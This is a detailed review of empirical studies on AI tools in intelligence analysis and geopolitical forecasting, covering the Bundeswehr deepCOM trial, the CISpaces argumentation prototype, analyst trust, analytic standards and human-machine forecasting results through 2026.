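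None of deepCOM's functions estimated probabilities. Nitzl and colleagues think the control group judged American intentions less well because it had read less of the material under time pressure. If so, the tool improved people's judgments by letting them read more in the time available, rather than by helping them weigh what they had read.

Better answers did not bring more confidence. On the three-point scale, participants averaged 2.02 and the experts 2.38, and the two groups of participants were about equally far from the experts. Nitzl and colleagues suspect that participants in both groups felt they had not seen everything. The five-minute limit may also have mattered, since it left about eight seconds for each rating. But participants were asked how confident they were "given the quality of the information available", and both groups had the same 50 articles. Finding a disputed claim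 faster does not make it more reliable, so flat confidence may have been the right response. Language models do not always leave confidence unchanged. In a trial on biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people who had language models mostly reported confidence of 90 to 100, while the control group's answers were spread much more widely.

### Two questions with nothing to find

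Two of the 21 questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the US air strike, and the right answer was "None". The other asked what evidence supported a conventional explosion without any release of poison gas, and "Nothing" was an acceptable answer, since even the Russian account involved gas. The AI search answered both incorrectly. According to Nitzl and colleagues, the language model always gives its most probable answer and always finds some passage that could fit the question.

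An analyst who trusted the first answer would tell a commander that the United States had struck together with allies, which could change the commander's view of who might be drawn into the war. The passage shown with the answer is only a partial safeguard. It lets a careful reader see that a government praised the strike but did not join it, as one of the 50 articles reported of Israeli leaders. But no single passage can prove that nobody else took part. To confirm that, the analyst has to read the other articles on the strike, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The exercise's rules also made the error more tempting, because every answer needed a source and the search had already supplied one.

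The soldiers in the deepCOM group outscored the control group on every question except the one about Germany's reaction to the strike, including both trick questions. Some of them must have rejected the search's wrong answer or found the right one without using the search. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many others copied the mistake, which would have directly measured automation bias. An article in CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of West Point's counterterrorism centre, warns of the same combination in counterterrorism work, where models can be confidently wrong and analysts think less because they rely on them.

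Nitzl and colleagues suggest several remedies, including models that draw on reliable external documents, training on specialist data, manual fact-checking and a statistical method that measures a model's uncertainty by checking whether the meaning of its answer changes between attempts. Drawing on external documents would not be enough by itself, because deepCOM was already answering from a fixed set of articles when it made these mistakes. The statistical method could miss a model that picks the same unsuitable passage every time. A simpler requirement is for the tool to be able to reply that it found no answer. Developers could test this by adding many more unanswerable questions, since two are too few to give an error rate.

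### Limits of the design

The experiment gives fair evidence of augmentation, since soldiers with the tool did better than soldiers without it. It cannot show synergy, because the researchers did not score the tool's answers separately. They could have done so with little effort by typing the 21 questions into the search and scoring the output by the same scheme.

Because the experts' answers were used as the truth, the scores measure agreement with seven people, and a participant who found something they had missed could get no credit for it. Nitzl and colleagues acknowledge this. The deepCOM group matched the experts fully on two questions and may have surpassed them, but the scoring could not show it. Some of the propositions could have been checked against a better standard. In October 2017 a joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical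 Weapons held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin. Other propositions were forecasts, such as that Russia would counterattack US allies in the region, and by the time of the experiment it was possible to know that Russia had not done so.

The participants were students, who may not be much like working analysts. Nitzl and colleagues assume that experienced analysts would see even more value in the tool. They are at least as likely to see less, because they already know where to look and have more to lose from a plausible wrong answer. There were also few enough articles for keyword search to be manageable. In a database of thousands, the AI search might well have a bigger advantage, but it would also have more passages from which to build an answer to an unanswerable question.

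One of the four authors works for Aleph Alpha, which built the tool, but the article declares no commercial or financial relationships that could count as a conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that this affiliation affected the scores. However, someone had to decide how many points to give each free-text answer, and the article does not say that the markers were unaware of which group an answer came from.

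The weakest claim is that AI saves time. In an earlier version of the article, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024) compared the experts' 3 hours and 49 minutes with the deepCOM group's 30 minutes and assumed "a massive time saving". The 2025 version says only that AI can lead to time savings, but the comparison does not support even this. Both the deepCOM group and the control group stopped at 30 minutes because their time ran out. By the same reasoning, the control group's keyword search would also have saved more than three hours. To measure the saving, the researchers would have had to let both groups work until their answers reached a set standard.

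The design also cannot show which of the three functions raised the scores. Only a trial that switched them on one at a time could do that. In a survey after the experiment, the deepCOM group rated the summaries 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness in military analysis, the search 3.4 and the tagging 3.1. Participants said the search's direct answers could speed up their work. Three people had meant to find articles by their tags but gave up, partly because the software had labelled people as places.

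### Other trials on documents

No one appears to have published a replication of the deepCOM experiment with a language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to an independent check is *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. Some of the staff answered questions about an insurer's long financial report, and two graders who did not know who had used AI marked each answer from 0 to 4.

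Staff with the tool scored 2.21 on average, compared with 1.89 for those without, and reported finishing in 33 minutes instead of 50. They did well when one section of the report held the answer, but did worse than the control group when a good answer required collating information from the whole document. This matches the distinction Nitzl and colleagues proposed between short facts and assembled arguments, though the country, tool and subject were different. People who had done poorly on an earlier test without AI gained the most, which is a reason to doubt that the Bundeswehr result would be larger among experienced analysts.

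The marking may explain part of the improvement in quality. Two questions could be read as yes-or-no questions, and 35% and 25% of the control group's answers to them were little more than a yes or a no. Such answers earned one point at most, while the tool tended to produce longer ones. A second group at the bank analysed a large insurance dataset. In that group, the staff with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, below the control group's 36.5, and saved no time. Many in this second group were data specialists who had chosen the task, and they had little room to improve.

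In *Developing HATIT*, Paletz, Kane and colleagues (2024) studied teamwork through an exercise in which one intelligence shift hands its work to the next, using 59 documents about a fictional world. They ran it before the release of ChatGPT, so it probably preceded the Bundeswehr study, which Nitzl and colleagues had believed to be the first of its kind. Some participants had an AI agent that summarised documents in conversation and sorted social media posts by topic. These participants had a more accurate picture of who knew what, but they also reported more frustration and time pressure, which can happen when a tool adds one more thing to consult.

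In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and compared its analysis with earlier work by untrained people recruited online. The people found 17 of the key facts, all in full detail, but only 4 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key. When GPT-4 could analyse the documents in its own way, it covered 10 of the hypotheses at least partly, including 6 fully, but only 6 of the facts, none in full. When the researchers made it work step by step, it covered more facts (9) but fewer hypotheses (3).

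This differs from the Bundeswehr result, in which the tool was most useful for facts, but the tasks also differed. The soldiers asked deepCOM for particular facts, while GPT-4 had to pick out which details in the documents mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that people could gather the facts and the model could then propose explanations, or that the model could go first and people could question its evidence, but they tested neither arrangement. Their study has scores for people alone and for the model alone but not for the two together, whereas the Bundeswehr experiment lacks only a score for the tool alone.

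## CISpaces and what professional analysts need from a tool

The tool in the Bundeswehr experiment could search articles for a claim, but it did not help soldiers weigh conflicting claims. CISpaces (Collaborative Intelligence Spaces) is a research prototype for that task. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers designed it with professional analysts and what other analysts thought of it. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the research.

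Five experienced analysts from an international agency first spent about three hours describing their work to the researchers. They said they routinely argue against each other's conclusions, often have to rely on second-hand information, and want to know where it came from. Above all, they wanted any new tool to save them time.

Analysts already have a standard method for comparing explanations, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. They list the hypotheses in a table and mark which evidence fits or conflicts with each one. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) explains that looking for conflicts counteracts confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But the table is useful only once the analyst has some hypotheses. CISpaces is meant to help with the earlier step of working out which explanations the evidence allows.

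### How the software works

The analyst moves reports from an incoming feed into a workspace, where each becomes a box, and adds boxes for their own claims. Green links connect a statement to one it supports, and red links to one it contradicts. The analyst can label a supporting link with a common pattern of reasoning, such as relying on an expert. Each pattern comes with critical questions, which for an expert include how credible the person is and whether other experts agree.

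The software then looks for sets of arguments that can be accepted together, using a method that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. No argument in such a set may attack another member. If an argument outside the set attacks a member, some member must attack that argument in return. The software finds every set that meets both conditions and cannot be enlarged without breaking one of them, and presents each set as a hypothesis.

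Toniolo and colleagues demonstrate this with a fictional city, Kish, where a pumping station has exploded and people are falling ill. A simplified version needs four arguments:

- L: a charity's laboratory reported toxic bacteria in the water, so the water contains them.
- G: those bacteria reacted with chlorine and released a gas, which exploded. This depends on L.
- R: a report says that someone planted a device at the station, so there was a device.
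- D: the device caused the explosion. This depends on R.

G and D attack each other, since only one can explain the explosion. The software therefore finds two hypotheses, {L, R, G} and {L, R, D}. Both contain the laboratory's finding and the report of a device, because these don't contradict each other.

Suppose the analyst asks whether the laboratory is competent to test water. The software adds an argument, Q, that it is not. Q attacks L, and also G, which depends on L. Because nothing attacks Q, the only remaining hypothesis is the bomb, {Q, R, D}. If the analyst then finds the laboratory's accreditation and adds it as argument A, which attacks Q, both explanations return.

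| Stage | Hypotheses the software shows |
|---|---|
| Before the question | {L, R, G} and {L, R, D} |
| Question asked, no answer yet | {Q, R, D} |
| Accreditation found | {A, L, R, G} and {A, L, R, D} |

In the middle row, the bomb is the only explanation left, although nobody has learned anything new about a bomb. The software treats an unanswered question as a refutation. Toniolo and colleagues intend this to make analysts defend their assumptions, and it will if they question every hypothesis equally hard. An analyst who questions only the explanation they dislike can eliminate it without any evidence against it. The software also doesn't show which surviving hypothesis is more likely. Toniolo and colleagues left out ways of ranking arguments to reduce the training analysts need.

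CISpaces also records the provenance of each item: where it came from and who changed it. In the full Kish example, one hypothesis is that people are ill because the emergency services handed out contaminated supplies. This depends on a statement that the services may be using local water. The provenance record shows that a charity officer took the statement from a year-old crisis report, which a safety coordinator had based on field observations and water samples. Once the analyst enters the report's age as an objection, the statement fails, and so does the contamination hypothesis, one of three in the example. The gas hypothesis still explains the explosion but no longer explains why people are ill, so the analyst knows what to investigate next.

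A third function, which sends questions to the public and turns the replies into arguments, works less convincingly. In the example, ten residents of Kish report the temperature and colour of their tap water. The average temperature is 21.1°C, just above a preset limit of 20°C, so the software counts it as evidence of contamination. Six of the ten call the water clear, which the software counts as evidence against contamination. The overall result is inconclusive, which is reasonable, but an average of 40°C would have led to the same result, because the software considers only whether the average is above the limit.

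### What six analysts thought of it

Toniolo and colleagues then asked six expert analysts from the UK and the US, none of them from the earlier group, to watch a ten-minute video of the tool in use. The analysts, who did not use the software themselves, answered 35 multiple-choice questions on a five-point scale and 17 open questions.

Most of the typical answers were favourable. The analysts agreed that CISpaces was relevant to their work and could make an analysis more robust. One valued seeing two or more hypotheses side by side with the support for each. Another liked that colleagues could follow a person's reasoning, and a third called the provenance support unique in their experience. All six thought provenance very important, as long as nobody could edit the record and it stayed hidden until someone asked for it. One explained that the same information often arrives in several versions,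 which an analyst then mistakes for independent reports.

The analysts' main complaint was that the tool would take too much time. One wrote that writing out all the boxes and drawing the links would take ten times as long, and that analysts don't have that time. Another thought the tool might be better for training. Several saw more use for it in strategic questions that run for months, or in complex problems that many analysts share. They were wary of replies from the public, which might be unreliable or deliberately misleading. They also doubted that the tool would work with their agencies' existing systems, and pointed to security rules that restrict sharing.

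Toniolo and colleagues conclude that the methods in CISpaces may advance performance in intelligence analysis, but nobody in their evaluation solved a problem with the tool, so it did not measure performance or compare analysts working with and without the tool. The answers show that six experts liked the idea. A statistical model of what would make analysts adopt the tool gave the odd result that better output and greater ease of use both made it seem less useful. Toniolo and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and treat this part of the evaluation as tentative.

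They also attribute the drawbacks to the interface and poor integration with other systems, not to the underlying methods. But the reasoning method is partly responsible, because it cannot work unless the analyst writes down every claim and link. A better interface would shorten that job but not remove it. Extracting claims automatically could help more. A later version, CISpaces.org, extracts them from open sources and also drafts reports, though the analyst would then have to check the extraction.

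### How intelligence staff gain and lose trust

Dorton and Harper studied tools that intelligence staff had already used. In their study, 29 people from across the US military and intelligence agencies described 30 incidents at work in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. The most common factors were how well the system performed and whether people could understand its output. Most incidents involved at least two factors, so a single improvement would often not have been enough.

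*Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) reexamines the same incidents to see how other people had affected users' trust. It found 27 such effects, 17 of which occurred before the person had used the system.

| What affected trust | Times |
|---|---|
| Whether users or subject experts had helped develop the system | 10 |
| Who had labelled or entered the data, and how carefully | 7 |
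| Confirmation from people who were not using the system | 4 |
| Colleagues who could no longer spot its errors | 2 |
| Colleagues who misused its output | 2 |
| Technical help close at hand | 1 |
| No way to report problems to the developers | 1 |

One participant distrusted a system because the analysts who labelled its training data had not been allowed to answer "I don't know", so the system had learned from guesses recorded as facts. No explanation of an individual result would have revealed this. The participant knew only because they knew how the data had been labelled.

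In two of the incidents, colleagues had come to depend on a system and no longer kept up the knowledge needed to notice when it was wrong. Participants trusted the system less as a result. Their distrust was sensible, because an error does more harm when nobody in the office can recognise it.

Dorton admits that some of this may not be about trust. Someone who distrusts a system because of bad training data may just be predicting that it will perform badly. People also described the incidents from memory, so their accounts can't show whether those who gained trust were right to do so.

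The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached a compatible conclusion in its 2022 report, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, after consulting people with a stake in the technology. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the report found that machine learning could help analysts sift and rank large amounts of data, but that much would depend on the analyst's expertise. It advised anyone introducing such tools to study analysts' real working environments first, because how analysts handle the output varies so much with the setting.

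People's statements about trust can also differ from their behavior. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Stephen Hood (2023) of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery, reports two sets of experiments on people working with AI recommendations. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the recommendations came with more explanation. They said they had relied on the AI more, but their decisions showed that they had not. This is a reason to be cautious about questionnaires and interviews, including those in the two studies above. An agency that wants to know whether analysts rely on a tool has to record when they follow or override its recommendations.

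Hood's professionals were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI less. He suggests that having the choice may matter more than the amount of explanation. This choice is a small example of directability and should be easy to offer analysts.

### Explanations for developers and for analysts

When a tool flags a cargo ship as probably carrying weapons, its developer wants to know which inputs produced that result. The tool might have flagged the ship because it switched off its transponder for nine hours and sat lower in the water afterwards. For a photograph, the explanation might be a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the output. Either explanation can expose a fault, for example if the brightest part of the map is a caption in the corner.

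An analyst has to tell a minister why the ship is probably carrying weapons, and then answer questions. The minister might ask whether honest ships also switch off their transponders in those waters, perhaps for fear of pirates. The minister might also ask whether the report of weapons came from the same informant as last month's false alarm, and what would change the analyst's mind. The list of inputs shows how the software reached its output, but it doesn't answer these questions, and the analyst needs those answers to defend the claim about the ship.

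*Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperley, 2021) offers a way to describe the gap. It was written for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the UK security and intelligence agencies partly fund. In its account, an explanation refers to a cluster of features, a belief about why they occur together, and a policy that justifies the belief and connects it to action. Here, the features are the nine hours of silence and the deeper hull, the belief is that smugglers hide while they load, and the policy is that this is reason enough to board the ship. A saliency map shows only the features, without the belief or the policy.

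Baber and colleagues add that an explanation succeeds only if both parties agree on which features matter, which depends on what each already knows. An expert on shipping and a new recruit may therefore need different explanations of the same alert. Baber, in *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves*, argues that an explanation should cover why a decision was reached and what follows from it, as well as the algorithm and the data. CREST's *AI and System Developers* notes that users find saliency maps intuitive but still have to infer the system's strategy from them, and may infer it wrongly.

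This is a framework, not a test, and some of its requirements are too demanding for software. A model trained on ship movements has no belief about why smugglers hide. If a language model supplies a reason afterwards, that reason may sound convincing even if it played no part in the result. It is safer for the tool to show the features, the sources and its past error rate on similar ships, and for the analyst to supply the belief and take responsibility for it.

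Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to build explanations around users' needs from the start. They interviewed analysts who work on criminal investigations, sorted the analysts' statements into a framework of what a question-answering system should explain, and designed a prototype called Pan based on that framework. They left testing it with analysts for later.

### Analytic standards and the fluent summary

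In the United States, intelligence analysts are formally required to defend their judgments. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its present form in 2015, sets standards for the agencies' analytic products, and several are directly relevant to AI drafts. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments, including its causes and what would change it. They must distinguish reported intelligence from their own assumptions and conclusions, and consider alternatives. If a judgment differs from an earlier one, they must say so and explain why.

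The directive also defines terms for likelihood. "Likely" and "probable" mean a chance of 55 to 80%, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Confidence is separate and depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst may consider an event likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant. The directive forbids stating likelihood and confidence level in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

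Treating evidence as certain has had serious consequences. Toniolo and colleagues cite the British inquiry into the Iraq war, which found that the government had presented intelligence on Iraq's weapons as certain without acknowledging its limits.

An invented example shows how a well-written summary can do the same. Three reports arrive about a brigade in a neighbouring country. In an intercepted call, an officer says the brigade has orders to move to the border. A newspaper quotes an unnamed official as saying it will go there for an exercise. An informant says it is about to move, but he got this from the newspaper. A language model summarises the reports: "Multiple sources indicate that the brigade will probably deploy to the border."

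The sentence reads like finished intelligence and all three reports support it. However, it breaks the standards in at least four ways:

- "Multiple sources" hides the fact that the informant and the newspaper are one source. This is the double counting that the analyst in the CISpaces evaluation warned about.
- "Probably" looks like an estimate of 55 to 80%, but nobody estimated anything. The model may have chosen the word because it is common in such sentences.
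- "Indicate" blurs what the reports say with what someone concluded from them.
- The exercise has disappeared, although it is the innocent explanation and the minister would want to know about it.

Linking the sentence to the reports would not solve this, because a reader who checked quickly would find three real documents that all mention the move. To see the problem, the reader would have to open the informant's report and notice where he got his information. A provenance record like the one in CISpaces could show the connection if someone had entered it.

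The model may also write "probably" one day and "possibly" the next from the same reports. A reader who knows the directive would mistake this for a change of judgment and look for the reason.

A second program could check the draft. *Co-Arg* (2018), which describes another tool for mapping arguments, lists criteria that would suit this check, including whether a report identifies its sources, assesses their credibility, and states its assumptions and what information is missing. The CIA wants its planned AI "coworkers" to do a similar check. Software can easily confirm that a draft contains a sentence about its sources, but to confirm that the sentence is true it needs the records behind the reports, which for some informants very few people are allowed to see.

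British officials face the same problem. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and the signals agency GCHQ commissioned a report on how to communicate intelligence that comes partly from AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) was written by CETaS, the Turing Institute's centre for security research. According to Tsolova's (2024) summary for the trade body techUK, it recommends formally accrediting AI systems used in intelligence analysis. The systems would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of their biases. Individual organisations would then judge whether a system suited a particular problem.

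### What agencies have said and what they have published

US agencies have quickly adopted general-purpose AI tools. In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told an Amazon conference that a chatbot was in use across the intelligence agencies. The same year Frank Whitworth, then head of NGA, said his agency had begun to issue some products that no human had worked on, and that it labelled them as such. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff commercial language models for research, drafting and image analysis, starting with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon said that connecting the model to Google Search would make the output reliable and greatly reduce invented answers, but its announcement gave no error rate. The CIA plans to go further and use teams of AI agents.

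None of these agencies appears to have published a trial in which analysts did the same work with and without the new tools. They may well have run some in secret, and they have good reasons not to tell an adversary where a tool fails. But without published results, outsiders have to rely on the agencies' own claims that the tools help. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis*, a 2024 joint report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues for adopting human-machine teams, but its argument does not replace a trial.

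Agents make the lack of evidence more serious, because they choose what to read as well as how to summarise it. *Teaming up with information agents* (2021) describes an experimental analysis tool from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Analysts could use the tool by hand, let it run autonomously, or work together with its agents. In the autonomous mode, they could not correct the agents' mistakes or control which sources the agents used. TNO built the shared mode for that reason, and regarded it as a first step. An officer in charge of several agents would need at least those two controls, as well as a way to see which sources the agents had rejected.

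Hood recommends that managers measure how well a person and an AI perform together, as well as how often the AI is right. US agencies are in a good position to do this, since Directive 203 already requires them to evaluate samples of their finished products against its standards. They could give two groups of analysts the same past question and the same reports, let only one group use the chatbot, and have the usual evaluators grade the results without knowing which group wrote them. Grading a third set of drafts, written by the chatbot alone, would show whether the analysts had improved on its work.

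## Geopolitical forecasting by people and machines

Before chatbots became common, IARPA funded the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a large public trial of people working with and without machine help. It asked research teams to combine human and machine forecasts of world events. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entrant, SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), and its results from April to November 2019.

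The trial had 1,085 forecasters and 398 questions, on subjects such as elections, battle deaths, flu cases and oil prices. Each question had two to five possible outcomes, a closing date and a rule for settling the answer. One was about the price of petrol in Nairobi in November 2019. The forecasters were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, not intelligence analysts. They earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. They gave each outcome a probability, which they could revise until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 87 days on average.

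### The Brier score

The competition measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between the forecast and what happened:

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{C} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $C$ is the number of possible outcomes, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

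Suppose a forecaster gives a president a 70% chance of leaving office by December and a 30% chance of staying. If he leaves, the score is $(0.7-1)^2 + (0.3-0)^2 = 0.18$. If he stays, it is $(0.7-0)^2 + (0.3-1)^2 = 0.98$. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.5. Some studies count only one of the two outcomes, which halves all these scores.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes in the 70% has an expected score of 0.42 if they report it ($0.7 \times 0.18 + 0.3 \times 0.98$). Claiming certainty would give a worse expected score of 0.60, because the forecaster would still have a 30% chance of being wrong and would then score the full 2 points. The competition also averaged each score over all the days a question was open, so forecasters gained by being right early.

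### What people saw, and how SAGE combined the forecasts

SAGE randomly assigned its 547 forecasters to three groups. The first group could search for relevant news and saw charts of past data on the 177 questions for which such data existed. The second group also saw, on the same charts, a forecast from an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that projects a series of numbers from its own past. The third group could change the type of model, the range of data and the forecast itself. Forecasters did not have to follow the machine forecast. A separate control group of 538 people, on a different platform, had neither charts nor machine forecasts.

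The software then combined everyone's forecasts into one. It kept only the most recent 40% for each question and gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often in small steps, or wrote fuller reasons. It also adjusted the result for overconfidence in individuals and underconfidence in crowds, whose averages tend to be too close to the middle.

The machine forecast came last. In SAGE's most accurate version, it had the same weight as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series and four on the others, so it had the most influence where few people had answered. Suppose that, on a question with a data series, people put an event at 40% on average and the model puts it at 60%. With 24 average forecasters, the model has a quarter of the weight and the combined forecast is 45%. With only two, the model has 80% of the weight and the combined forecast is 56%.

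### What the machine forecasts added

SAGE's best official method had a Brier score of 0.307, compared with 0.340 for the control group's best, an improvement of about 10%. But SAGE's method drew on the control group's forecasters as well as its own, which gave it about twice as many people.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated that applying SAGE's way of combining human forecasts to the control group alone would have produced 31% of the improvement. Adding SAGE's forecasters raised this to 97%, and including the machine forecasts in the final average supplied the rest. The gain from adding SAGE's forecasters combines the benefit of charts and machine forecasts with the benefit of a larger crowd, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

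On only the questions for which SAGE's strongest model had a forecast, combined forecasts from people who had seen machine forecasts were 6% better than those from people who had not. Adding the model's forecasts to the final average improved the result by another 2 to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself.

Individual forecasters benefited unevenly. The table shows Brier scores rescaled so that the average is zero on every question, with lower scores better.

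| What people saw | Forecasters | Mean score | Score at the edge of the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charts or machine forecasts (control) | 538 | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 190 | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Charts and a machine forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable models | 199 | 0.002 | −0.508 |

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that machine forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones, because skilled people know when to use them. But scores varied more in the second SAGE group than in any other, so it is also possible that some people used the machine forecast well and others badly, regardless of their skill. A stronger test would measure skill before showing anyone the machine forecast. The adjustable models made little difference because people rarely used the controls, which suggests that adding options is not enough to make a system directable.

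On the 153 questions that allowed a direct comparison, the two main models beat the plain average of human forecasts but did slightly worse than the best combination of forecasts from people who had seen no machine forecast. Part of the models' shortfall came from a few very bad forecasts, some of them caused by faulty data. People and models tended to do well on different questions (the correlation between their scores was only 0.3), so combining their forecasts should help. Adding a slightly weaker model to the crowd did produce a small gain, but this is only a hint of synergy.

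The system's clearer benefit was that it let people cover more work. When Benjamin and colleagues removed forecasters at random from the data, accuracy fell much less if the machine forecasts stayed in. They consider this the system's real advantage, and it may well be for an agency that has more questions than analysts.

### Language-model assistants for forecasters

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested an assistant that forecasters could talk to. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online answered six questions about the end of December, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month. Each person had one of three assistants:

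- GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest language models, with instructions to reason like a "superforecaster", the term for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.
- The same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before.
- An older, weaker model with instructions to give no forecasts at all. This was the control group.

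None of the assistants could search the internet. The average forecasting error was 24% smaller in the group using the GPT-4 superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller in the group using the biased GPT-4 assistant. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could easily be due to chance.

One question, which asked for Bitcoin's "hash rate" (a measure of the network's computing power), strongly affected this result. Some people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The median answer in the biased group was about 100,000 times higher than in the superforecasting group and happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the gains were 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the biased one. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, but the biased assistant helped with or without it.

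They suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with the model made people think harder. A more mundane explanation is that people had to estimate raw quantities, and many had no idea of the right order of magnitude. When asked directly how many commercial flights would be operating worldwide on 31 December, the biased assistant overestimated by 46%, yet its users had by far the smallest errors on that question. An estimate about 50% too high is still much better than a wild guess. If this explains most of the gain, the gain may not extend to probability forecasts, which always lie between 0 and 100%.

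The control group may also have made both assistants look better. Its members had to consult a weak chatbot that would not forecast, and no group worked without an assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule out that assistants make people forecast worse than they would alone, though they think this unlikely. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), notes that the experiment does not isolate the cause of the gain. A follow-up could give one group only the model's numerical forecast, another a conversation with the model but no numerical forecast, and a third neither.

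The biased assistant improved the typical user's forecasts, but it made the group's combined forecast worse when the Bitcoin question was excluded. The median forecast then had an error of 0.28 in the biased group, 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 in the superforecasting group, presumably because the biased group's errors were now in the same direction and no longer cancelled out. With the Bitcoin question included, the biased group had the best median, so this finding is fragile. An agency that issues one assistant to all its analysts still has reason to check their combined forecasts as well as their individual ones.

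*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for a similar effect among experienced forecasters on the website Metaculus and found no sign that AI biases had passed into their judgments. However, the study did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, and these forecasters are unusually careful about calibration.

### AI forecasters against skilled people in 2026

GPT-4 forecast poorly on its own in 2023. By autumn 2026, the best AI systems did about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments.

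The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), it reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute warned that the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation because its superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024. It planned a new human round for the autumn.

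Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they do better in teams. It also points out that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, independently supports the concern about copying. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the market price. A system can therefore come close to the top on these questions by repeating the market price. An intelligence service often has no market to copy, especially on questions it keeps secret.

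Live tournaments compare machines with current human forecasters instead of an old baseline. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in early 2026. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

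These contests mostly test forecasts of whether something will happen. Ministers also want to know what will happen if they act, for example whether sanctions would make a ceasefire more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

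### Whether a person still improves the best AI forecast

Averaging forecasts works because the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of its members minus a term for how much they disagree. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), by the forecasting firm Mantic, uses this identity to choose mixtures of AI models. Suppose a person puts an event at 60%, an AI system puts it at 90%, and it happens. Counting only that outcome, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast is 75%, with a squared error of 0.0625. The difference of 0.0225 is the disagreement term, which here is the square of each forecast's 0.15 distance from the average.

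The average forecast beat the typical member's but not the AI system's. Over many questions, weighting the person and the machine equally improves on the machine alone only if the person's errors differ enough from the machine's to make up for being larger. This condition is easier to meet if the person gets less weight. In 2019 SAGE had to decide how many people's forecasts a model's should count for, but the question now is how much less weight a person should get than a model.

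No published trial appears to have tested human-machine teaming directly on geopolitical questions with the best systems of 2026. The closest result comes from business, where *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared human experts' and language models' predictions about new ventures. Averaging the best person's predictions with the best model's did not improve on the model's alone. The study combined predictions made separately, so it does not show how well the experts would have done working with the model.

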